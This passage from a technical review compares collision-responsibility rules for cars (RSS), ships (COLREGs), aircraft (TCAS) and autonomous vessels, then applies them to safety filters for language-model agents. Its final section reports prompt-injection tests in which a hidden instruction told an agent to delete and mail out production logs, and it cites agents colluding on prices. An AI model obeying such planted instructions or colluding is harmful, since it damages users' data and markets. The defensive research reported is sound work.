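| | Milder assumptions | Stricter assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes at no more than (B) | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Rear car brakes at no less than (b) | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
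| Rear car's distance while responding | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's distance while braking | 36.75 m | 55.1 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 25 m | 20 m |
| Safe gap | 22 m | 45.4 m |
| Cars per hour in one lane | about 2,700 | about 1,440 |

The stricter assumptions double the gap and almost halve the traffic. If B were infinite, every car would have to treat the car ahead as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, which determine what each driver may assume about the others.

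### Dangerous situations, proper responses and blame

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Each car may accelerate sideways towards the other during the response time and must then brake sideways until it stops moving sideways. The distance is safe if a small gap μ remains at the end. In an example with the same half-second response time, sideways acceleration is at most 0.2 metres per second squared, sideways braking is at least 0.8 metres per second squared, and μ is 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight then need 16 centimetres between them. If one drifts towards the other at half a metre per second, they need 63 centimetres.

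A situation is *dangerous* when both distances are unsafe. The *proper response* depends on which distance became unsafe last. If the cars were already side by side and one drifted too close, both must stop moving towards each other. If they were already in line, the rear car may accelerate at up to a for the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than B.

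When two cars meet head-on in the same lane, both must brake, but the one going the wrong way must brake harder. If the car going the right way must brake at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 6, they need about 131 metres between them when each is travelling at 20 metres per second.

A car is *responsible* for a crash if it did not carry out its proper response. Two cars can share responsibility if neither did.

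At junctions, one route usually has priority. As long as a car on the other route can still stop before the junction, it is no danger and a car with priority need not react to it. At 10 metres per second and with the milder assumptions, stopping takes 15.3 metres. However, priority does not entitle a driver to hit anyone. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light must brake if there is enough room. Similarly, if a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light, a car that hits them is responsible only if it had room to stop.

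Buildings, parked vehicles and other traffic can hide road users. A driver who had to allow for hidden cars travelling at any speed could never pull out of a side road. RSS therefore lets the driver assume that hidden cars stay below a set speed, which may be higher on the route with priority. It also lets the driver assume that the visible car ahead is responding properly to whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, a car driving at 30 metres per second would have to stay about 45 metres behind the next one, even if it could react at once and brake at 10 metres per second squared.

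### If every vehicle responds properly

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that no vehicles collide if all of them follow these rules. Their proof considers one pair of cars and uses induction over successive periods of time. The pair starts in a situation that is not dangerous, and it cannot collide while this remains so, because cars that touch are too close in both directions. The safe distances are defined so that, once the situation becomes dangerous, the proper responses prevent a collision until the danger is over or the cars have stopped approaching each other. The next period then begins from a safe situation.

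In the milder example, suppose the front car starts to brake at 8 metres per second squared when the gap is exactly 22 metres. Half a second later the gap is 20.75 metres. The formula now gives a minimum safe gap of 35 metres because it allows for a new response time, so the situation counts as dangerous. But the rear car has already used its response time, and it now needs exactly the 20.75 metres that remain.

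The proof assumes that every road user complies at all times, that brakes deliver at least b, that nobody exceeds the assumed limits, and that the cars know each other's positions and speeds. It also requires that a car can carry out its responses to all its neighbours at the same time.

The proof handles hidden vehicles with a second induction, over the distance between two cars. If a third car blocks their view of each other, it is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by the induction both already respond properly to it. The printed proof covers only this case. It assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user, although the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building at a junction. The speed limits for hidden cars are meant to deal with buildings, but the proof does not show that they do.

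### Compared with a barrier certificate

RSS and the pairwise certificate both use stopping distances to keep a pair of vehicles always within a set of states from which a prepared manoeuvre can still avoid a collision. For RSS, this set is slightly larger than the set of safe distances because it also includes dangerous situations in which the cars are already responding.

The pairwise certificate lets a robot follow closely in convoy because it restricts the leader's braking as well as the follower's. Under RSS, the leader may brake at any rate up to B at any time, so the follower needs a gap of 22 metres.

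The rear car has nearly all the responsibility for avoiding a collision because of a convention that drivers already know, regardless of which car has the better brakes. A car's capability determines only how far back it must stay. The cars don't need to negotiate or agree on numerical shares, and each can work out its duty from what it sees, provided that the assumed limits hold. The car responsible for avoiding a collision is also the one to blame if one happens, which was not true of robots that divide the work by braking power.

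The certificate also restricts a robot gradually as the margin shrinks, whereas under RSS a car is unrestricted until the distance becomes unsafe and must then brake firmly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the RSS limits for emergencies and leave comfortable driving to a separate planner.

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas. Its method keeps a barrier condition but, like that of Remy and colleagues, learns from recorded behaviour how road users share responsibility for meeting it, whereas RSS prescribes the division. The method can also help investigators analyse unsafe driving after the event.

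### A front car that stops too fast

Suppose the rear car keeps the 22-metre gap from the milder example, but the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8. The front car stops after 20 metres, which leaves the rear car 42 metres to stop. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, as its proper response requires, the rear car needs 47 metres, so it hits the front car at about 28 km/h.

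Under the basic rules, the front car is responsible because it braked harder than B. This result is odd if the driver braked to avoid hitting a child. A higher B would prevent this result, but all cars would have to keep longer gaps.

The rear car may be able to brake harder than the minimum. If it brakes at 8, it stops with 4 metres to spare. The basic rules would still excuse it for braking at 6, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a duty to evade. When another road user fails to respond properly, a car must take any evasive manoeuvre that would avoid the crash, as long as this stays within the assumed limits and does not break the car's duties towards anyone else. A rear car that could have braked at 8 but did not is therefore also responsible.

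Under this duty, the car decides whether a manoeuvre would work by assuming that the other road user keeps its present acceleration until it stops. The car need not swerve into a lane where it would come too close to someone else, even if a crash there would be much milder.

A crash can also happen with nobody clearly to blame. Suppose the rear car is driving at 20 metres per second with no room to swerve. The front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car 30 metres ahead of the rear car. The rear car needs 47 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 51 km/h. It is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not part of the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this case, which does not contradict their theorem because one road user did not comply.

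### Three vehicles and conflicting duties

On a straight road, a car must brake for vehicles ahead but never has to speed up for a vehicle behind. If several vehicles ahead each limit its acceleration, obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. The computation grows only linearly with the number of neighbours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that these requirements could easily conflict if a car also had to accelerate when another approached fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to speed up and brake at once, like the middle robot in the corridor.

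The requirement that a car brake could still conflict with the limit on how hard it may brake, unless every b is below every B. The paper allows these values to differ between vehicles, so whoever sets them has to preserve this order.

Merging roads create another conflict, because a car between two routes might have to keep straight for a neighbour on one route and follow a curve for a neighbour on the other. The model resolves this by having the car brake along its own path for one neighbour and stop its sideways movement for the other, which it can do at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is easy to verify that no conflicts remain.

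Read literally, however, their sideways rule contains a contradiction. Suppose three cars drive side by side. The middle car drifts left towards its neighbour, and the right-hand car drifts left faster and closes in on it. The printed rule makes the middle car accelerate to the right because of the left-hand car, but also to the left because of the right-hand car, until its sideways speed is zero. Accelerating to the left cannot bring that speed to zero, because the car is already drifting left. The rule was evidently written for cars that drift towards each other. Requiring each car to stop its own sideways movement would remove the contradiction.

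### Ice, hills and better brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined the physics behind the following-distance formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They confirmed the formula for common situations but found a class of crashes that it misses. Intel funded the work and employed Weast, so it is not a hostile review.

The formula compares where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has much better brakes, it can stop behind the front car's final position and still run into it on the way. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, and the front car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the rear car at 8. With the response time and acceleration used above, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car comes 1.9 metres closer before the speeds match. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof tacitly excludes this case by assuming that b is smaller than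 B. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for this case, which uses the smallest gap during braking.

Their larger concern is that nobody knows the braking values precisely. Friction depends on the tyres and the exact strip of road beneath them, so one car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind slides on ice slightly to the side. A downhill slope weakens braking, and a tight curve uses up part of the tyres' grip. The front car may also stop faster than any brakes allow, for example by hitting a boulder that has just fallen onto the road.

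Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second for many combinations of braking limits. If the rear car can brake at no less than 0.6 g and the front car at up to 1.0 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has exceptional grip, it is 727 metres. If the rear car has the best brakes and the front car has the worst, it is 1.4 metres. Using a single worst-case value for all roads would therefore make the car useless on a dry day.

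Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as dry flat road or possible ice on a slope, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car must judge which region it is in from evidence such as the temperature and recent rain. The proof is exact within each region, but the car may have chosen the wrong region. They did not test the scheme on the road.

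Researchers need data to determine how cautious the values can be before traffic suffers. Koopman and colleagues cite a motorway simulation that compared RSS with human drivers at various settings. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites a study in which researchers calibrated the model with recordings of everyday car-following.

### Rules that a computer can check

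The original proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, and each new traffic scenario needs its own rule and its own proof. Ichiro Hasuo and colleagues developed a program logic for this purpose. As *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains, its statements have the form

[P] α [Q] : S

This means that if condition P holds at the start and the car carries out the manoeuvre α, then α ends, the goal Q holds at the end, and the safety condition S holds throughout. For RSS, P is the safe-distance condition, α is the proper response, and S is the absence of collisions.

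The goal Q is an addition to the original model, which protects a car from blame but does not ensure that it reaches its destination. In Hasuo and colleagues' main example, a car has to change lanes and stop at a given point on the hard shoulder. They split the task into steps and work backwards from the last one. The condition needed at the start of each step becomes the goal of the step before it, and the condition for the first step is one the car can check before it begins. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to junctions, and *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the hard-shoulder example to model a whole safety architecture.

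*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that the RSS rules for distances along the road prevent collisions. It then converts the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and runs the code in a simulation that reports any disagreement with the model. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) leaves out the physics and expresses RSS as obligations and permissions, so a program can derive their consequences.

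These methods can find contradictions and missing cases in the rules, but they cannot show that a real front car will brake no harder than B.

### Standards, regulation and use

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models (IEEE, 2022). It does not prescribe RSS. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing and validating the values for these assumptions, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to set. IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. An amendment approved in 2025 did not change these limits.

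Weast chaired the working group for more than two years. IEEE reported that in 2022 its acting chair came from Waymo and its secretary from Uber, so the standard is not the project of a single company. But a company in the group does not necessarily use RSS.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, credible tests, continuous monitoring of vehicles in use and a device that records safety-relevant data. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The text is UN Regulation 185 and covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

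The rules leave manufacturers to argue that their vehicles are safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, describes this as a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, in place of a single performance threshold. A manufacturer could use an RSS proof as part of that argument, but would also have to show that its sensors, brakes and assumptions are good enough. The recorded data could help investigators check whether a car responded properly before a crash.

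The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision. UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, while a UN official quoted by CTV News expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object (European Commission, 2025). In September 2026 the responsible working party was still discussing a revised guide to interpreting the rules (GlobalAutoRegs).

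Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and Mobileye's test fleet of fully automated vehicles used RSS. Nvidia published an alternative that year, the Safety Force Field, which also builds on the space road users need to brake. These 2019 sources do not show what today's driverless taxis use.

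## Right of way at sea and in the air

Ships had rules about who must avoid whom long before cars existed. The duty that applies to two powered ships on crossing courses has hardly changed since 1897 and is now part of the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). Like the road rules of responsibility-sensitive safety, the COLREGs assign duties by position and direction of travel, regardless of which ship is more agile. They also require the ship with right of way to be predictable.

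### One ship turns and the other holds its course

Rules 13 to 15 distinguish three kinds of encounter between powered ships:

| Encounter | Who gives way | What the other ship does |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Both, each turning to starboard (right) | – |
| Crossing | The ship that has the other on its starboard side | Holds its course and speed |
| Overtaking | The overtaking ship | Holds its course and speed |

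Rule 16, as reproduced in Maritime SA's *RULE 11*, requires the *give-way* ship to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". In a crossing, it should also avoid passing ahead of the other ship if it can. The other ship, called the *stand-on* ship, holds its course. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that holding course makes a ship easy to avoid, whereas two ships that both change course could collide.

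In the terms used for robots, the give-way ship has a share of 1 and the stand-on ship a share of 0, as after an auction. But unlike a robot that an auction leaves without a duty, the stand-on ship must keep its course and speed. For this reason, the US Coast Guard rejects the phrase "right of way" in *Where can I get a copy of the Navigation Rules?*, because the rules impose responsibilities and grant no rights.

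Both ships have to classify the encounter the same way. According to *Head-on Situation*, a seamanship text, a ship is overtaking if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out to the side), which is more than 112.5 degrees from the other's bow. Suppose a faster ship approaches a slower one from behind and to the right. At 110 degrees the encounter is a crossing, and the slower ship must give way. At 115 degrees the faster ship is overtaking and must give way. If the slower ship measures 115 degrees and the faster one judges the angle to be 110, neither gives way, and their shares add up to zero.

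The rules require a ship that is unsure whether it is overtaking another to assume that it is. Both ships may then give way, but this is usually less dangerous than neither giving way.

### When the give-way ship does nothing

Officer of the Watch's *Colregs Rule 17 Action by Stand On Vessel* (2016) sets out the stages of Rule 17, which governs the stand-on ship. At first the stand-on ship must hold its course and speed. It *may* act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action. It *must* act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer avoid a collision alone.

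Suppose two ships on a collision course need to shift their paths by 250 metres relative to each other, and each can accelerate sideways at 0.05 metres per second squared. In t seconds one ship shifts its path by ½ × 0.05 × t² metres, so it needs 100 seconds to cover the 250 metres alone. If both ships act and their shifts add up, they need 71 seconds.

The stand-on ship's duty to act therefore begins 100 seconds before the collision. If the give-way ship was only slow to act and now turns too, the ships can start turning up to 29 seconds later and still avoid each other. Fixed shares provide no such reserve, because with half shares each ship would have to move 125 metres aside whatever the other did, and they would collide if only one of them did so.

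The reserve is not enough if the give-way ship never turns, because a stand-on ship that starts 80 seconds before the collision shifts its path by only 160 of the 250 metres. To avoid a completely passive ship, the stand-on ship has to use the earlier permission in time.

Late action by both ships is dangerous because their manoeuvres may cancel out. In a crossing, the give-way ship is on the stand-on ship's port (left) side and will normally turn to starboard to pass behind it. If the stand-on ship turned to port, it would head for the same water. Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship that uses its permission to act must therefore not turn to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow. The US inland version, in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, adds that the give-way ship still has a duty to keep out of the way.

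### What counts as early?

An officer can judge what "early" means, but it has to be defined numerically for a program. Even courts have had to decide when the duties begin. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court heard its first appeal about a ship collision. Briggs and Hamblen, writing for the court, held that the crossing rules can apply before the give-way ship is on a steady course.

Designers usually start with the *closest point of approach*. If p is the position of one ship relative to another and v its relative velocity, and neither ship changes course or speed, they will be closest after a time T, at a distance D:

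T = −(p·v)/|v|² and D = |p + vT|

Two ships on courses at right angles, each 2 kilometres from the crossing point and moving at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots), have T = 200 seconds and D = 0. "Risk of collision" then becomes a condition such as D below 500 metres and T below ten minutes. "Early" becomes a deadline, and "substantial" becomes a minimum change of course.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, combines these conditions into rules. Its operators include G ("always") and F ("at some point"), with a time interval attached where needed. A give-way rule has roughly this form:

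G(persistent crossing → F[0, τ] give-way turn)

In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), a ship must turn within τ seconds whenever a crossing encounter persists. An encounter exists if the other ship's position and orientation lie within set ranges and a collision is possible. It persists if it was absent a moment earlier and then lasts throughout a set reaction time, so a single noisy measurement does not trigger a turn.

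Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, use rules for two powered vessels that they formalized in 2021. They rank the rules by priority and add an emergency rule. A check then removes every action that would break a rule, and the learning program chooses among the rest. In simulated critical encounters, their controller never broke the formalized rules or collided, while controllers trained without the check often did both. The 2025 work instead searches for situations in which the controller breaks a rule and trains it on those. This made compliance more consistent in tests with two vessels but does not guarantee it.

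In such results, "always complied" means that the ships satisfied the formulas. If the minimum turn is 20 degrees, a ship that turns 19 degrees breaks the rule even if it passes a kilometre clear, while a ship that makes a 20-degree turn too late to help much may still comply. The COLREGs also require "good seamanship", which is even harder to formalize because it covers what an experienced officer would do when the other rules do not fit. A priority order and an emergency rule capture some of this, but only for cases the designer foresaw.

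Barrier functions can express other parts of the rules. Thyri and colleagues applied barrier functions to unmanned surface vessels in 2020. The usual circular safety distance does not distinguish between passing ahead of a ship and passing behind it. Suppose the safety distance is 500 metres and both ships travel at 10 metres per second. If the give-way ship would reach the crossing point 80 seconds before the other, they would come no closer than about 570 metres, so the filter would let it cross ahead. If the designer extends the forbidden region to 1,500 metres ahead of the other ship's bow, the give-way ship has to pass behind.

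The duty to stand on fits a barrier filter less well. With half shares, the filter would also make the stand-on ship turn or slow down, which Rule 17 forbids at that stage. The designer has to give the stand-on ship a share of zero at first and raise it later, which requires a test for when the other ship has failed to act.

### A third ship

Suppose ship A is heading north. Ship B approaches from the right, heading west, and will cross A's path 2 kilometres ahead. Ship C approaches from the left, heading east, and will cross it 3 kilometres ahead. All three move at 10 metres per second. If no ship changes course or speed, A and B will collide after 200 seconds. Without B, A and C would collide after 300 seconds. B and C will pass a kilometre apart, so they do not need to avoid each other.

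A has B on its starboard side, so A must give way to B. C has A on its starboard side, so C must give way and A must hold its course and speed. A therefore has to slow down or turn for B while keeping its course and speed for C.

Suppose A gives priority to its duty towards B and halves its speed for 200 seconds. It passes about 700 metres from B and reaches C's path 100 seconds later than planned. C also halves its speed for 200 seconds, to do its own duty. If A had held its speed, C would have passed about 700 metres from it. But both ships are now 100 seconds late, so A and C meet at the crossing point after 400 seconds.

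| | C halves its speed | C keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| A halves its speed | A and C collide | All pass at least 700 m apart |
| A keeps its speed | A and B collide | A and B collide |

The only safe combination in the table reverses the duties between A and C, since the stand-on ship slows and the give-way ship carries on. C could instead slow for longer, or B could use its permission to act if A doesn't, but the pairwise rules do not select any of these solutions.

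In practice, C's officers would keep watching, see A slow down, and adjust. They could also call A by radio. A program can do the same, but a simple rule that giving way takes priority over standing on determines only what A does. To predict A's action, C must have B on its radar and work out A's duty to B. If a headland hides B from C, A's slowing looks to C like a breach of its duty to stand on.

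This gap remains in recent formal work. *Staying on Spec* (2026), which monitors whether a vessel is following the rules under uncertainty about the other vessel's motion, notes that encounters are always specified for two vessels. A planner can still handle several ships by applying the pairwise rules together and looking for a path that satisfies them all. Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17*, do this with three planning layers, the last for emergencies. They simulated three scenarios, including encounters with several vessels under different rules and with vessels that ignored the rules, and their vessel avoided collision in all three. Three scenarios are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they test the planner on one vessel rather than on every ship at once.

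*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) instead treats the encounter as a game among all the participants, whose preferences come from ranked legal rules. A game can represent how A's best choice depends on C's, but when several outcomes are possible, someone still has to decide which one the players should expect.

### Coordinated climbs and descents

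Two airliners resolve this ambiguity by communicating. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders. When a collision may be less than a minute away, it gives the pilots a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". The two aircraft's units exchange messages so that their advisories are complementary. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one reverses its selection.

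This works only if both crews obey. On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 69 of them on the Tupolev, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the collision.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. Less than a minute before the collision, the air traffic controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, a crew member pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending.

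*View of the events (last minute)*, an appendix to the investigation, records that TCAS issued an advisory for the Tupolev's crew to climb faster eight seconds before impact. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, after each had descended 1,110 feet. Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisory could have separated them if it had been the only one. The controller did not know what advisories the crews had received, and the advisories did not depend on the controller's instruction.

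FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators put some of the blame on the Tupolev's pilots, but criticized the Swiss air traffic service, Skyguide, most widely and found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous. In a passage FlightGlobal quotes, they explain that TCAS allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. Crews may then have to depart from a controller's instructions and from the general right-of-way rules.

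*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier incident, on 31 January 2001, in which two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided in almost the same way. It also notes that US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, while international regulations did not specify which to follow.

International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller contradicts it. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing an advisory when one aircraft moves the wrong way, which gives the other aircraft a fallback like the stand-on ship's.

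### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). As of October 2026 it is voluntary. IMO plans to set up a framework for collecting experience with the code from December 2026, then adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

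IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships, but not warships or high-speed cargo craft. It gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones and requires them to follow the COLREGs. An autonomous navigation system should assess the risk and act in good time. Its action should not create another situation that poses an intolerable risk to its own ship or others, a requirement directly relevant to the three-ship case. But the navigation chapter sets no minimum passing distance, turn or deadline, and it does not rank duties that conflict. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes this part of the code as goal-based, so the designer has to propose a solution and convince the ship's flag state that it is safe.

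The code also requires a counterpart to the robots' fallback manoeuvre. A ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a *fallback state*, which the designer has defined and assessed in advance and which should not endanger other ships. Stopping may not be enough at sea. If ship A in the example stopped because of a fault, it would no longer be holding its speed for C.

A human master must be responsible for the ship at all times and be able to intervene. The master may work from a control centre ashore if nobody is on board. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The ship should also keep records of its automated decisions for at least 30 days so that investigators can reconstruct them.

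NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* questions whether these principles are compatible. Leaving decisions to the ship removes humans from the core of its operation, where the IMO says they should be, but a ship that doesn't make its own decisions may not be autonomous as the code defines it. Under the code, operators should have ample time and information to take over. In the earlier calculation, a master who takes over after the stand-on ship's duty to act has begun has at most 100 seconds and can no longer prevent the collision without the other ship's help.

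## What carries over to many interacting AI agents

Robots, cars and ships can all be described by their positions and velocities, and the harm to prevent is a collision, but software agents have no such common description. An agent built on a language model acts through *tool calls*, such as reading a file, making a payment or running a program. Many agents with different owners and goals may share databases, budgets and markets, while each has information about only part of what the others do. If each agent has its own safety filter, the agents resemble a decentralized robot team.

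*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Robots can also miscoordinate, as when two dodge to the same side, or come into conflict, as when one rams another. Collusion has no counterpart here, because a barrier certificate never has to stop robots from cooperating. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) adds that a group of agents with complementary skills may reach general intelligence before any single system does, and therefore calls for safeguards for groups as well as for individual agents.

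The certificate carries over almost unchanged when a language model commands a physical machine, because its proof does not depend on the task controller. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that correct the model's commands before they reach the motors. The published filters for agents that act only on software protect one agent at a time, so most comparisons between these agents and robot teams are inferences.

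### What counts as the state

A barrier filter needs a measurable state and a model of how commands change it. For a language-model agent, the natural choice of state is the whole transcript, meaning every prompt, call and reply so far. But a transcript's length isn't fixed, and there is no obvious way to measure how close it is to an unsafe state.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, rule out barrier filters for tool-using AI agents because those filters start from a dynamical model. They keep the idea of a filter but replace the model with data. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether it is in a protected directory. The unsafe set contains the states in which an irreversible, harmful tool call has already happened.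 The engineer also lists the possible outcomes of each type of call, and logs of earlier runs show how often each outcome occurs.

From these data, a program computes an upper bound on the probability of harm within k more calls from state s:

risk(s, k) = the largest possible value of Σ p(s′) × risk(s′, k − 1)

The maximum covers every permitted call and all outcome probabilities p consistent with the logs. The risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 once the agent has stopped. The calculation works backwards from the last step, as in the pursuit game between robots, but here the opponent is the agent itself. The program starts by permitting every call and forbids calls one at a time until the risk falls within a budget. The bound then holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, for any agent behind the filter, so an operator can replace the language model without recalculating it.

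Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system, where the agent had to get confirmation before changing a production file. In 30% of episodes on average, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out. They ran seven controllers for 150 episodes each: a scripted agent and three small language models, each model in two settings. Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With it, none caused harm in 1,050 episodes, which is compatible with an average rate of up to 0.29%. Without the filter, 31 of 39 attacks on the largest model succeeded. That model completed 55.3% of tasks both with and without the filter.

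The size of the margin for error matters. When Baheri and Wei allowed no margin and treated the logged frequencies as exact, the method certified zero risk because the logs contained no accidents, but an adversarial controller then caused harm in every trial.

The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant to what a call will do. Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact recording confirmation, and a statistical test detected the omission in four of seven testable cases. Passing such a test does not prove that the chosen facts are complete.

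Other agents make this assumption harder to meet. If one agent can change permissions or move files between another's calls, the outcome of a call depends on events that the second agent's facts leave out. In Baheri and Wei's theory, if this dependence can shift the outcome probabilities by half a percentage point, the bound can rise by that much with every call. Ten calls could therefore add 5 percentage points, which was the entire risk budget in the file-system test. Baheri and Wei leave how to combine logs from agents that share an environment to later work.

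A second group of filters works inside the language model, where the state is easier to define. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains barrier functions on a model's *hidden states*, the internal values it computes while generating text, to steer it away from unsafe text. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter keeps these values at least a set distance from a toxicity boundary, and illustrates the filter on a small simulated model. The designer can measure the hidden states exactly, but a classifier determines which of them count as toxic. The proof does not cover what another agent does after reading the text.

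Sometimes the state is easy to measure but the unsafe set is unknown. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) cites market simulations in which independently aligned agents settled on prices above the competitive level. A filter could read every price, but defining h would require knowing the price that competition would have produced.

### Large steps and unsafe stops

A robot's limited acceleration restricts how far h can fall before the next control step. An AI agent, however, can delete a database with a single tool call, with no intermediate steps at which a filter could slow it down. A condition that tightens gradually is of little use against such a call, so the filter has to forbid it in advance, as Baheri and Wei's does.

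Money behaves more like distance. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use the margin

h = budget − total price of the shopping cart

In one test, an agent has to bring an overfull cart below $50 before checkout and can remove at most five items. If the cart holds five items at $20 and three at $10, removing the expensive ones leaves $30. An agent that starts by removing the three cheap items has only two removals left and can't get the total below $60. It can no longer meet the limit, just as a robot moving too fast can no longer stop in time to avoid a collision. One of the language models tested failed in this way.

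Their filter, *ReGuard*, learns from simulated outcomes which states allow recovery and which action to substitute. It kept seven of eight carts within budget, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a driving test where the agent receives a written description of the road, the agent with ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the true positions succeeded in 85.2% of runs, and the best general-purpose model prompted to act as a filter succeeded in 39.5%.

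The learned filter helps, but it fails far too often to be a certificate. ReGuard also detected only 56% of the actions that its own fallback failed to recover from. Training requires a simulator that identifies harm reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many fields lack one.

They also dispute that stopping is always safe. In their driving test, a guardrail that merely blocked dangerous actions had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked one, whereas a real car would have kept rolling. Baheri and Wei, by contrast, assume that an agent can always hand over to a human without harm. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that edits files one at a time, but an agent that stops halfway through transferring records may leave two databases inconsistent, and if it has locked them, other agents have to wait. Such an agent would need a fallback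 that undoes or completes the transfer.

### Ten agents and one service

A collision involves two robots, but a group of AI agents can cause harm that no two of them would cause alone. Suppose ten agents use a service that processes 100 requests per second and crashes if its backlog exceeds 500 requests. Each agent's filter allows 20 requests per second, so any two agents together send at most 40, and all 45 pairwise checks pass. But if all ten agents send 20 requests per second, the service receives 200. The backlog grows by 100 requests per second, and the service crashes after five seconds.

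Even in the corridor where three robots' conditions conflicted, the harm was still a collision between two of them. Here it depends on the total, so the barrier function has to describe the service. With h = 500 − backlog and the agents' request rates u₁ to u₁₀ as the commands,

dh/dt = 100 − (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀)

and the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh becomes

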